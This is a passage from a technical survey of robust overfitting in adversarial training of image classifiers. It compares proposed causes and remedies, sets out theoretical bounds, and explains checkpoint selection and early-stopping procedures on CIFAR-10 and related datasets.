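One version of MLCAT scales up the loss on these images. It removed the fall in robust accuracy and raised the best accuracy under PGD-20 from 52.29% to 56.90%, but accuracy under AutoAttack dropped from 47.99% to 28.12%, so the PGD-20 gain did not reflect real robustness. Another version shifts the weights before each update to raise the loss on these images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.70% at the best checkpoint and 50.32% at the last, compared with 47.99% and 42.08% for plain training.

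*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) confirms that the weight-shifting version limits how closely the network fits its training images. More than 40% of the images had a loss below 0.5 after the first decay with plain training, compared with 20% at epoch 200 with MLCAT.

### Changing the labels

Hard images may do damage because their labels no longer fit them after the attack. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, argue that one-hot labels, which give the true class a probability of 100%, are too confident for some attacked images. For example, an ambiguous photograph of a dog may already lie near the boundary between dogs and cats, and the attack pushes it closer. Two networks with different random starting points largely agreed on which training images were hard, with a rank correlation of 0.85, so the difficulty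 seems to come from the images rather than from a particular training run.

Networks can also memorize bad labels. Dong and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label, and TRADES still reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training set. Plain PGD training failed to converge on the same task.

Temporal ensembling is meant to discourage memorization by keeping a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalizing departures from it. With this method, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 0.97 points, from 50.59% to 49.62%, compared with 5.90 points for plain training. With label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount, it fell by 4.63 points. This suggests that the right target differs between images. However, temporal ensembling also applies a strong penalty, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty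 from the effect of using different targets for each image.

Dong and colleagues also tried removing suspect images. They used co-teaching, in which two networks train side by side and each chooses which images the other learns from, leaving out those whose labels look wrong. The fall in accuracy under PGD-10 shrank from 7.72 points to 0.75, although the best accuracy also dropped, from 52.64% to 51.27%. This is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' experiment, in which the fall remained after they left out large-loss images. Using a second network to choose the images may account for the difference, but neither experiment tests that.

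*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* treats the mismatch as mislabelling. The attack changes what an image plausibly shows, but training keeps the original label. If the perturbation reduces the correct probability of "dog" from 100% to 90%, labelling every such image "dog" is equivalent to mislabelling a tenth of them.

The paper's most informative experiment used perturbations fixed before training. An adversarially trained network supplied perturbations for 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a new network trained on the altered images in the ordinary way. With perturbations of 16/255, test error rose partway through training. It did not rise when the training images were clean or had Gaussian noise at 80/255.

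Robust overfitting can therefore occur without the network and the attack continually adapting to each other, though the account of Wang and colleagues might suggest otherwise. The result is still consistent with false associations, because the fixed images also contain patterns from the wrong classes. The false-association and label-noise explanations are nearly the same, since a dog image with added cat-like patterns is also an image whose label is partly wrong. Wang and colleagues object that memorizing bad labels cannot explain why ordinary training hardly overfits. But under the label-noise explanation, the perturbation itself makes the labels bad, which would account for the difference.

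If so, better labels should reduce robust overfitting. The same paper replaced the original labels with probabilities from an adversarially trained network, adjusted automatically to reduce the noise, and reported that very little robust overfitting remained. Consistent with this explanation, *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) found that error under attack rose sharply as the share of random labels increased, while error on clean images grew much more slowly. Robust overfitting likewise harms robust accuracy far more than clean accuracy.

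### Perturbing the weights

Memorization also affects the weights. A network is "flat" if small shifts in its weights hardly change its loss on attacked images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that flatness drops markedly during robust overfitting, so early stopping selects a flatter network. Dong and colleagues compared four complexity measures and found that flatness tracked the gap between training and test robustness most reliably.

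*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) makes flatness part of the training objective. If $\rho(w)$ is the average loss on attacked images for a network with weights $w$, the aim is

$$\min_w \max_{\|v_l\| \le \gamma \|w_l\|} \Big\{\rho(w) + \big[\rho(w+v) - \rho(w)\big]\Big\}.$$

The term in square brackets is the extra loss from shifting the weights by $v$, and it is small when the loss is flat around the current weights. The constant $\gamma$ limits the shift in each layer $l$ to a fixed fraction of the size of that layer's weights. Finding $v$ needs at least one more forward-backward pass per batch, which adds about 9% to the computation in PGD-10 training. When Wang and colleagues tested the method under AutoAttack, robust accuracy fell by only a quarter of a percentage point between the best checkpoint and the last.

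Shifting the weights can prevent the fall in robust accuracy, but this does not show that a lack of flatness causes the fall, because the shift also raises the loss on images that the network has nearly memorized. MLCAT shifts the weights for those images alone and does at least as well. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that softening only the labels also makes the loss landscape flatter. The reduced flatness may simply be an effect of memorization.

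### Features that classes share

Wei and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the loss of features shared between classes. To measure sharing, they multiply each feature in the network's last layer by its weight for a class and average the results over attacked test images from that class. They then compare classes by the cosine similarity of these averages. High similarity means that two classes rely on the same features.

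This explanation also starts from one-hot labels. Wheels help a network distinguish a car from a cat, but they also raise its score for "truck", which a one-hot label penalizes. Early in training, the benefit outweighs the penalty. Once the loss is small, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels, even though they would still help on new images. A soft label that gives "truck" some probability reduces the penalty for using wheels. A network trained on a teacher's soft labels used features shared between classes about as much at the last checkpoint as at the best one.

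The loss of shared features was negligible with a limit of 2/255 and grew as the limit rose to 8/255, as did robust overfitting. But the score for shared features also collapsed to 2.1 during catastrophic overfitting, the sudden failure of single-step training. Wei and colleagues attribute both failures to the same mechanism, but the collapse is equally consistent with a score that falls whenever robustness does, whatever the reason. Soft labels do not settle the question, because they also limit memorization. A more decisive experiment would make a network keep its shared features without changing the labels.

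### Changing the attack's objective

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, attribute robust overfitting to the loss function that the attack maximizes. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on classification error, so lowering it is a sound way to train the network, but raising it need not cause a mistake. Suppose one perturbation gives the true class a probability just above 10% and each of the nine other classes just below 10%. The network is still right, but its loss is about 2.3. Another gives the true class just under 50% and one wrong class just over 50%. The network is now wrong, but its loss is only about 0.7. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy would choose the first perturbation, even though only the second causes a mistake.

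BETA-AT, their alternative, uses the best targeted attack (BETA), which maximizes the margin

$$f_j(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta),$$

the amount by which the score of a wrong class $j$ exceeds that of the true class $y$. The attack runs once for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. The network then trains on that perturbation with cross-entropy as usual. With ten attack steps, accuracy under PGD-10 was 45.67% at the best checkpoint and 45.39% at the last, while plain PGD training fell from 46.74% to 39.90%. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of the wrong objective and that the correct one is enough to remove it.

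The experiment does not isolate the effect of the attack's objective, however, because the amount of computation also changes. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image, so ten steps for each class require about 91 forward-backward passes per batch instead of 11. A PGD attack with the same amount of computation would have been a fairer control. It is also puzzling that the final PGD model has 42.62% accuracy under APGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, but only 39.90% under the supposedly weaker PGD-10. More importantly, adversarial weight perturbation and ReBAT nearly eliminate the fall in robust accuracy while still using cross-entropy for the attack, so most robust overfitting can be prevented without changing that objective.

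### Separating cause from symptom

Wang and colleagues compared several of these methods on a pre-activation ResNet-18. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and its MLCAT row matches the figures Yu and colleagues published.

| Method | What it changes | Best (%) | Last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | | 47.51 | 42.31 |
| Temporal ensembling | Training targets | 50.12 | 49.09 |
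| Adversarial weight perturbation | Weights | 50.09 | 49.85 |
| MLCAT | Weights, for small-loss images | 50.70 | 50.32 |
| ReBAT | Learning rate and training targets | 51.13 | 51.22 |

All four remedies make it harder for the network to memorize attacked images, so the success of any one of them is weak evidence for the explanation that inspired it.

Experiments that remove one factor and keep the rest are more informative. When the learning rate stays at 0.1, robust accuracy does not fall, even though the images, labels and attack are the same as in a normal run. Unsuitable labels evidently do little damage until the network can memorize them. In the experiment with fixed perturbations, the network could memorize its training images in every condition, but test error rose only when the perturbations were adversarial. The most likely cause is therefore that attacked images no longer suit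 their labels and the network is able to memorize them. It is less certain how this memorization weakens the network on new images. The class-pair test supports the explanation that the network learns false associations, while no comparable test supports the explanation that it loses shared features.

Stopping soon after the decay also limits memorization, and it saves computation. But the four remedies also improve the best checkpoint by 2.6 to 3.6 points, which stopping plain PGD training at its peak cannot do.

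## Theoretical results on training time and robustness

The experiments suggest that networks memorize attacked images, but they do not show why a network would do this instead of learning a rule that generalizes to new ones. They also give no formula for when to stop training. Theorists have studied both questions using models of training simple enough to allow proofs. Such a model is useful for early stopping if it predicts a peak in robust accuracy, connects the peak to learning-rate decay, or gives a way to calculate the stopping time.

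### Why memorizing is easier than being robust

Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, study networks that classify clean test images and attacked training images well but attacked test images badly. They first ask how many parameters such a network needs when there are two classes and $N$ training images of $D$ numbers each. They assume that the classes lie more than twice the perturbation limit apart, so a robust classifier exists, and that a network of moderate size (polynomial in $D$) can classify clean images accurately, though not robustly.

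Their construction takes this ordinary network and overrides it near the training images:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } \|x-x_i\| \le \epsilon \text{ for some training image } x_i,\\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every attacked training image gets its correct label, and new images get the ordinary network's output. Checking whether an image is close to one particular training image takes roughly $D$ parameters, so the overrides add roughly $ND$ in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. Robustness on new images can require far more parameters. Li and Li prove that for some data distributions that meet the same assumptions, no network whose size is less than exponential in $D$ achieves it. The proof bounds the number of different decision boundaries that a network of a given size can represent.

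For CIFAR-10, $ND$ is $50{,}000 \times 3{,}072$, or about 154 million. Real networks can need fewer parameters. In Li and Li's experiments, a 34-layer Wide ResNet with a width factor of 10, which has about 46 million parameters, reached 99.57% robust accuracy on the training images, compared with only 64.19% for a width factor of 1. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their smallest networks predicted the same class for every attacked image, although ordinary training made them accurate on clean ones. Fitting attacked images therefore takes extra capacity, which is consistent with the construction.

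However, the exponential requirement is a worst case, and nobody has shown that it applies to photographs. The constructed classifier is also no more robust on new images than the ordinary network, whereas adversarially trained networks withstand the attack on about half of the CIFAR-10 test images. The argument also cannot predict a peak during training, because it compares finished networks.

### Three phases of learning

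Li and Li's second result does follow training over time. Each image in their model consists of patches. One patch contains the signal, a fixed pattern whose sign gives the class, and the others contain random noise. In a photograph, the signal might be a cat's whiskers and the noise an uninformative background. The attack can only weaken the signal, but it is strong enough to remove nearly all of it. A two-layer convolutional network then trains on a mixture of clean and attacked images, in three phases:

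1. The network learns the signal. All images push the weights in the same direction, and growth speeds up as the weights get larger.
2. Learning of the signal stalls. The network already classifies the clean images correctly, so they produce little gradient, and the attacked images contain too little signal to add much.
3. The network memorizes the noise. The loss on attacked images is still high, and their noise patches are the only remaining means of reducing it.

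By the end of training, the network recognizes each attacked training image by its background. This doesn't help it classify new images, which have different backgrounds. Li and Li prove that clean test error and robust training error approach zero, while robust test error is at least about one half.

They also estimate how long the first and third phases take. Dividing one estimate by the other gives, up to constant factors,

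$$\frac{T_{\text{memorize}}}{T_{\text{learn}}} \approx N\left(\frac{\text{signal strength}}{\text{noise strength}}\right)^3.$$

The best time to stop would be between the two, and the interval is longer with more images or a clearer signal. Lowering the learning rate slows both phases equally, so learning-rate decay has no special role in the model. In the CIFAR-10 runs that Wang, Li and colleagues trained for up to 1,000 epochs, however, lowering the rate set off the fall.

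Li and Li's theorem explains the gap between training and test robustness better than it explains a fall in test robustness during training. They prove that robust test error is high at the end of training, but not that it was much lower earlier. Even after the first phase, an attacked test image contains very little signal for the network to use.

Li and Li's synthetic experiment does not settle this either. The network reached 98.5% clean test accuracy and 100% robust training accuracy, but only 17.5% robust test accuracy. But they set both the signal strength and the perturbation limit to 10, so the attack could erase the signal completely, leaving no information about a test image's class. No classifier could have exceeded 50% robust test accuracy. The better evidence is that the measured signal and noise components grew in the predicted order.

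Li and Li used CIFAR-10 to measure how steeply the loss can change as the input varies within the perturbation limit. As training went on, the loss became flatter around training images and steeper around test images, which is consistent with memorization. The run lasted only 15 epochs, so it does not cover the late fall in robust accuracy seen in long runs.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can drive its robust training loss to zero and still have a small robust test error if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbation. The guarantee fails for larger perturbations. This result is compatible with Li and Li's theorem because their attack leaves almost no signal. Together, the two theorems are consistent with Wei and colleagues' observation that robust overfitting is slight at a perturbation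 size of 2/255 and much worse at 8/255.

### Stability bounds

Another approach asks how much a trained network depends on any single training image. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, call a training algorithm $A$ uniformly stable with constant $s$ if, for any two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one image,

$$\sup_z\; \mathbb{E}\big[h(A(S);z) - h(A(S');z)\big] \le s.$$

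Here $h$ is the loss on the attacked version of an image $z$, and the average is over the randomness in training. A stable algorithm cannot have a large gap between training and test loss, because a training image differs from a test image only in that the network trained on it, and replacing one training image changes the loss by at most $s$ on average.

To find $s$, Xiao and colleagues follow two runs that start from the same weights and use training sets differing in one image. With $n$ images, a step uses the differing image with probability $1/n$, and the weights may then move apart. At every other step both runs use the same image. In ordinary training with a smooth, convex loss and a small learning rate, such a step cannot push the weights further apart. In adversarial training it can, because the attack may choose a different perturbation for each network. Two perturbations can be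 up to $2\epsilon$ apart, so the gradients can differ even when the weights are almost identical. Adding up these small separations over $T$ steps with learning rates $\eta_t$ gives

$$\text{robust test loss} - \text{robust training loss} \;\le\; L\Big(2L_z\epsilon + \frac{2L}{n}\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t.$$

The constant $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and $L_z$ limits how fast the loss gradient changes with the image. At a fixed learning rate, the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. More training images shrink only the second term. The first term grows with the perturbation limit $\epsilon$ and is zero in ordinary training. An earlier bound by Xing, Song and Cheng did not depend on $\epsilon$, so it could not explain why adversarial training overfits more than ordinary training.

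This theory does predict a best stopping time. Longer training lets the gap grow but also brings the training loss closer to its minimum. Balancing the two at a fixed learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$T^* = \frac{\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|}{\eta\sqrt{2LL_z\epsilon + 2L^2/n}},$$

where $\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|$ is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones. Training should stop earlier if the perturbation limit or the learning rate is higher. Nobody knows this distance or the two constants for a real network, so Xiao and colleagues recommend using held-out data to decide when to stop. Yan and colleagues give the same advice for the Muon optimizer. Their theory accounts for its fast early progress, but they attribute the late fall partly to factors outside it, such as learning-rate decay. For networks that classify the nodes of a graph, *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*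 (2025) derives a bound on vulnerability that also rises with the number of epochs. Its practical suggestion is again to stop where measured accuracy under attack peaks.

### Testing the bound against training runs

Xiao and colleagues trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with perturbation limits from 2/255 to 10/255. At a fixed learning rate of 0.01, robust test accuracy fell during training, and faster at larger limits, as the bound suggests. The decline was close to linear in the number of steps at 2/255 and closer to the square root of the number of steps at larger limits. Both rates are within the range their theory allows, since they had proved that, for one constructed loss, the two runs' weights separate at least as fast as $\epsilon\sqrt{T}$. They do not explain why the limit would change the rate.

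Their runs went no higher than 10/255. In experiments by Wang, Li and colleagues, robust overfitting shrank above roughly that value, while the bound keeps growing.

The usual piecewise schedule is a harder test of the bound, which depends on the sum of the learning rates. Summed over epochs, the first 100 at a rate of 0.1 contribute 10, the next 50 at 0.01 contribute 0.5, and the last 50 at 0.001 contribute 0.05. The bound therefore grows by only 5.5% after epoch 100, which is when robust accuracy falls in these runs. At a constant rate of 0.1, the bound grows tenfold between epochs 100 and 1,000, but robust accuracy stays level.

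Xiao and colleagues used a cyclic schedule that raised the learning rate for 80 epochs and lowered it to zero over the next 120. They note that a cycle peaking at twice a fixed rate has the same sum of learning rates over the same number of steps, and therefore the same bound. They argue that cyclic schedules help because they usually need fewer steps, which makes them a form of early stopping. But the 200-epoch cycle that Rice and colleagues tested came closest of their smoother schedules to avoiding the rise in robust error, even though its sum is 20, nearly twice that of the piecewise schedule.

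None of this contradicts the theorem, because an upper bound on the gap can rise without the gap rising. But it makes the bound a poor guide to when robustness falls. The convexity assumption is one likely reason, since the loss of a deep network is not convex. Xiao and colleagues also prove a version without that assumption, but it requires the learning rate to shrink in proportion to $1/t$, which none of these schedules do.

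*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) later refined the bound by replacing the worst-case training set with an average one, so that it reflects the data distribution and the initial weights. The refined bound still grows with $\epsilon$ and $T$. It also still does not match the timing of robust overfitting, because the analysis covers a single pass through the training data, while robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 usually appears after about a hundred passes.

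Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, instead changed the training algorithm to remove the term containing $\epsilon$. Their method adds a penalty for moving the network's weights away from their running average. Under the piecewise schedule, robust test accuracy no longer fell on SVHN, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a 28-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10.

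| Training loss | Extra unlabelled images | SGD (%) | Modified algorithm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | No | 50.80 | 51.66 |
| PGD training | Yes | 58.41 | 59.14 |
| TRADES | No | 51.91 | 55.23 |
| TRADES | Yes | 59.45 | 62.76 |

The extra images add about 7.5 points in every case, and the gain from the new algorithm is about the same with or without them. These results fit a bound with two terms, only one of which shrinks with more data. They are weaker evidence that instability causes robust overfitting. Averaging the weights without the penalty gives similar robust accuracy, although the proof does not cover that case. For convex losses, the 2022 analysis shows only that averaging halves the bound.

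### Fitting noisy data in regression

Stability theory puts no price on fitting the training data closely. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, calculate that price for regression, where the aim is to estimate a smooth function from $n$ noisy measurements at points with $d$ coordinates. An estimator interpolates if it passes within a tolerance $\tau$ of every measurement. The attacker can move a test point by up to $r$. For the best interpolating estimator, facing the least favourable true function, the squared error under attack is of the order

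$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+d}} + \int \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,\|X_i-x\|\le r}\big(|\xi_i|-\tau\big)_+^2\,dx.$$

Here $\beta$ measures the smoothness of the true function, $\xi_i$ is the noise in measurement $i$, and the subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero. The first two terms apply to every estimator, one from the attack and one from limited data. Interpolation adds the third term.

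The proof of the third term supposes that the true function is zero everywhere. At each training point, an interpolating estimator must then come within $\tau$ of the noise. The attacker moves the test point to whichever training point within reach has the largest noise, and the error there is at least that noise minus $\tau$. To show that an estimator can achieve this rate, Peng and Yang take a good estimator and change its values only at the training points. Without an attack, these changes don't increase the error, because a new point almost never lands on a training point. Interpolation can therefore damage robustness without increasing ordinary error.

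A loose fit does no harm if $\tau$ exceeds a constant times $\sqrt{\log n}$. If $\tau$ is no larger than a fixed multiple of the typical noise, the harm depends on $nr^d$, roughly the number of training points within the attacker's reach. Once that number is about one or more, the error no longer shrinks to zero as data accumulate. Once it exceeds roughly $\log n$, the error grows with more data, because the attacker has more noisy points to choose from. In one simulation with $r=0.1$, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 points raised the attacked error of an exact interpolator from 1.233 to 2.246, while the error of an estimator that smoothed over the noise fell from 0.191 to 0.121.

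The analysis does not include training time, but networks usually fit their data more closely as training continues, so the result can naturally be read as predicting that robustness peaks before the fit becomes too close. The mechanism does not carry over easily to images. The damage becomes severe when $r$ reaches about $n^{-1/d}$, which for CIFAR-10 is $50{,}000^{-1/3072}$, or 0.996 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, while the usual limit is 8/255, or 0.031. Even if photographs varied in only 30 dimensions, the threshold would be about 0.7. An attacker on CIFAR-10 therefore cannot normally move a test image onto a memorized training image, so the harm must spread through the network in some other way, such as the false associations that Wang, Li and colleagues propose.

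A related bound avoids the need for nearby training points, but it concerns only the gap between training and test error. As More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove, an estimator whose output changes by at most $K$ per unit of input has a gap under attacks of size $r$ of at least

$$\sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{\text{training error}} + Kr\big)^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and the training error is measured without an attack. If $\sigma^2=1$ and $Kr=0.1$, reducing the training error from 0.25 to 0.04 raises the minimum gap from 0.64 to 0.91. The gap widens here because the training error falls, which does not imply that the test error rises.

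Peng and Yang's most direct evidence on stopping comes from a small experiment in which they trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel economy of cars. They used 300 cars for training and 92 for testing, and repeated this for 100 random splits. With weight and horsepower as the only inputs, the median ordinary error was lowest at epoch 30 and the median error under attack was lowest at epoch 20. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, ordinary error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while error under the stronger attack more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. Longer training did less damage with all seven predictors, in line with the theory's prediction for higher dimensions.

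The learning rate stayed at 0.001 throughout, so this peak did not require a learning rate decay. But because the network trained on unattacked data, the result is only analogous to robust overfitting. The ten-epoch difference also does not indicate how many epochs an image classifier needs. The order of the two minima matches CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy peaks while clean accuracy is still rising.

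## Checkpoint comparisons: when to stop and the cost in clean accuracy

Theory does not yet give a usable stopping time, so researchers find one by attacking held-out images during training and watching for robust accuracy to stop rising. This takes little compute and is reliable for ordinary PGD training. However, clean accuracy usually keeps rising after robust accuracy has peaked, so stopping at the peak gives up some clean accuracy.

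### The validation procedure

On CIFAR-10 the procedure has five steps:

1. Before training, set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images.
2. After every epoch, attack these images with PGD-10, using the same limit as in training, and record the share that the network still classifies correctly.
3. Save the weights whenever this share reaches a new high.
4. Once the learning rate has dropped for the first time, count the epochs since the last new high, and halt when the count reaches the patience (seven, for example).
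5. Restore the saved weights and evaluate them once on the test images, preferably with AutoAttack.

Without step 4, this procedure is checkpoint selection. The attack in step 2 has to run again for every checkpoint because perturbations that fool the network at epoch 50 may fail at epoch 60. Reusing a fixed set of attacked images would therefore overstate the robustness of later checkpoints.

Rice and colleagues tested checkpoint selection on a pre-activation ResNet-18. The checkpoint that did best on 1,000 held-out images had a robust test error of 46.9%. The lowest robust test error in the run was 46.7%, so choosing without the test set meant misclassifying 20 more of the 10,000 test images. The validation curve also followed the test curve closely throughout training. The procedure has changed little since. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) used 1,024 held-out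 images and PGD-20 to select checkpoints from 200-epoch runs.

### Noise and selection bias

A sample of 1,000 images sounds too small for this. If the true robust accuracy is 53%, the standard error of the measured value is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.53 \times 0.47}{1000}} \approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points on the full test set. But every checkpoint faces the same 1,000 images, so much of this error is common to all of them and cancels out when one compares them. The late fall in robust accuracy is also several points deep on CIFAR-10. Noise can therefore confuse checkpoints that are about equally good, but seldom a good one with a bad one, and the first kind of mistake costs little.

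The highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck, so it tends to overestimate the model's real accuracy. Checkpoint scores at the end of Rice and colleagues' Wide ResNet run had a standard deviation of 0.41 points. If ten checkpoints varied independently around the same average by that much, the best would score about 0.6 points above it on average. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing a checkpoint on held-out images and reporting its test accuracy, not its validation score. Choosing on the test set tends to inflate the reported result. Rice and colleagues found the effect small in their run, but half a point is enough to reverse the ranking of two closely matched methods.

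Researchers can also choose the wrong checkpoint when the validation set is small, which seems to have happened in the study of the Muon optimizer by Yan and colleagues. They selected checkpoints by $\ell_\infty$ robust accuracy on a small subset of images, and they warn that this may bias the comparison. In several runs, the "best" checkpoint was less robust on the full test set than the last one. The gap was largest for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Its $\ell_\infty$ robust accuracy was 9.22% at the "best" checkpoint and 13.48% at the last.

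### Which attack to monitor

That transformer had trained against a different attack from the one used to select its checkpoint. Yan and colleagues trained some networks against $\ell_1$ attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes to an image rather than the largest change, but still selected checkpoints by $\ell_\infty$ robustness. For a 34-layer Wide ResNet trained this way with SGD, the consequences were severe:

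| Checkpoint | Clean accuracy (%) | $\ell_\infty$ robust accuracy (%) | $\ell_1$ robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 47.59 | 19.39 | 33.27 |
| Last | 83.90 | 16.80 | 51.04 |

Selecting this checkpoint raised a type of robustness that the training had not targeted by 2.6 points, but lowered the targeted type by almost 18 points and clean accuracy by 36 points. For a network that has to withstand several kinds of attack, Yan and colleagues recommend monitoring the share of images that it classifies correctly under all of them.

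The attack used for monitoring must also be strong enough. Brooks and colleagues trained networks with loss functions that push the decision boundary away from each training image, using an estimate of the distance between them. One of these networks kept 49.26% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, the first of the four attacks in AutoAttack, but only 0.13% under all four. A researcher who monitored only that first attack would have ranked a model with almost no robustness among the more robust VGG-16 networks in the study. A different method, DyART, had 33.52% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 33.24% under AutoAttack.

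Clean accuracy is an even worse basis for choosing a checkpoint. Brooks and colleagues tried many training settings for DyART. The model with the highest clean accuracy, 84.89%, had a robust accuracy of 0.01% under AutoAttack, while another had a clean accuracy of 72.81% and a robust accuracy of 33.24%. These models differ in settings rather than epochs, but stopping at the highest clean accuracy would also favour a model with little robustness.

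For plain PGD training, PGD-10 is good enough for choosing an epoch. Robust accuracy falls from the best checkpoint to the last under both PGD-10 and AutoAttack. If a method changes the loss or weakens the training attack, running AutoAttack on a few candidate checkpoints is safer than relying on the PGD curve alone.

### Halting and the first learning-rate decay

Halting is most likely to end a run too soon just before the first learning-rate decay, when robust accuracy may have levelled off. Suppose the validation scores have been flat for 50 epochs, apart from independent noise. The chance that none of the next seven epochs sets a new high is then

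$$\frac{50}{50+7} \approx 88\%,$$

because the highest of the 57 scores is equally likely to fall at any epoch. A patience of seven would almost certainly end the run on this plateau, before the decay and the gain in robustness that follows it. Real scores are noisy at this stage too. In the Muon study, SGD's robust accuracy swung widely over the first 35 epochs, roughly the period before the first decay.

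This is why step 4 starts counting only after the decay. The condition depends on the learning rate rather than the epoch number. The SVHN runs of Rice and colleagues started at a low rate and peaked early, so a rule that waited until epoch 100 would have wasted up to 90 epochs. It would still have produced the best model, since step 3 saves new highs from the start. Schedules that lower the rate smoothly have no single decay after which to start counting, so halting suits them less well.

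Stopping a 200-epoch run at epoch 112 makes it 44% shorter. The validation attack adds about 2% to each epoch, so the net saving is about 43%. Waiting 20 epochs instead of seven before stopping gives more protection against stopping too early and still shortens the run by 37.5%. For the largest Wide ResNet in the Muon study, 100 epochs with SGD took almost 52 hours, so each epoch skipped would save about half an hour.

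Stronger checks soon use up the saving. PGD-20 doubles the compute for the check to about 4% of a training epoch's, and PGD-10 with five random restarts raises it to about 10%. AutoAttack would take far more. If 500 of the 1,000 images withstand it, those 500 alone would need about 950,000 single-image forward-backward passes, compared with about 539,000 for the training epoch.

### Clean accuracy at the best and last checkpoints

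In their appendix, Rice and colleagues report clean error at the checkpoint with the lowest robust error and at the end of training. In the table, a negative change means clean accuracy improved.

| Dataset and norm | Training | Clean error, best (%) | Clean error, final (%) | Change | Change in robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$ | PGD | 10.2 | 10.0 | −0.2 | +6.6 |
| SVHN, $\ell_2$ | PGD | 7.2 | 7.0 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
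| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | PGD | 13.9 | 13.4 | −0.5 | +8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | TRADES | 15.9 | 15.0 | −0.9 | +5.6 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | Single-step | 13.6 | 12.4 | −1.2 | +6.1 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | PGD | 11.3 | 11.0 | −0.3 | +2.7 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | Single-step | 10.5 | 9.9 | −0.6 | +2.4 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | PGD | 47.3 | 45.9 | −1.4 | +6.7 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$ | PGD | 37.5 | 39.9 | +2.4 | +5.7 |

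In these runs the extra epochs raised clean accuracy by at most 1.4 points, and usually by less than one, but reduced robustness by much more. Both clean accuracy and robustness fell on CIFAR-100 under the $\ell_2$ attack, as they did in the continued ImageNet runs. The appendix also lists an $\ell_2$ run of TRADES whose clean error rose from 15.7% to 33.9%. Its robust error was already 53.6% at the best checkpoint, nearly twice that of PGD training at the same limit. Rice and colleagues found no published settings for that case and used their own, so this run is weak evidence about TRADES.

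Smaller networks have more clean accuracy to gain. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* reports pairs of figures for a pre-activation ResNet-18, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Dataset | Clean, best (%) | Clean, last (%) | Robust, best (%) | Robust, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.67 | 84.91 | 47.35 | 41.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.33 | 57.42 | 24.79 | 19.75 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.72 | 47.62 | 17.20 | 15.40 |

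On CIFAR-10, training to the end instead of stopping early raises clean accuracy by 2.2 points but lowers robust accuracy by 5.9 points. On the two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet), stopping early loses almost no clean accuracy.

Some of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable even on CIFAR-10. The checkpoint that Rice and colleagues selected on held-out images had a clean error of 18.2%. With cutout, the best checkpoint had almost the same robust error, 46.7%, and a clean error of 16.4%. A stronger $\ell_2$ penalty gave a robust error of 46.4% and a clean error of 14.9%, although the paper's other figures for that penalty are inconsistent. Both methods seem to improve the best checkpoint's clean accuracy, but mixup does not, with a clean error of 19.0%. These are single runs, so a difference of one point could be chance, but the 3.3-point improvement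 with the $\ell_2$ penalty is less likely to be.

### Why clean accuracy keeps rising

For the Wide ResNet trained by Rice and colleagues, errors on clean inputs made up 13.9 points of the robust error at the best checkpoint and 13.4 at the end of training. Errors that occurred only under attack made up 29.3 points at the best checkpoint and 38.0 at the end. Robust error therefore rose because attacks could change many more of the network's correct answers, even though its clean error fell slightly.

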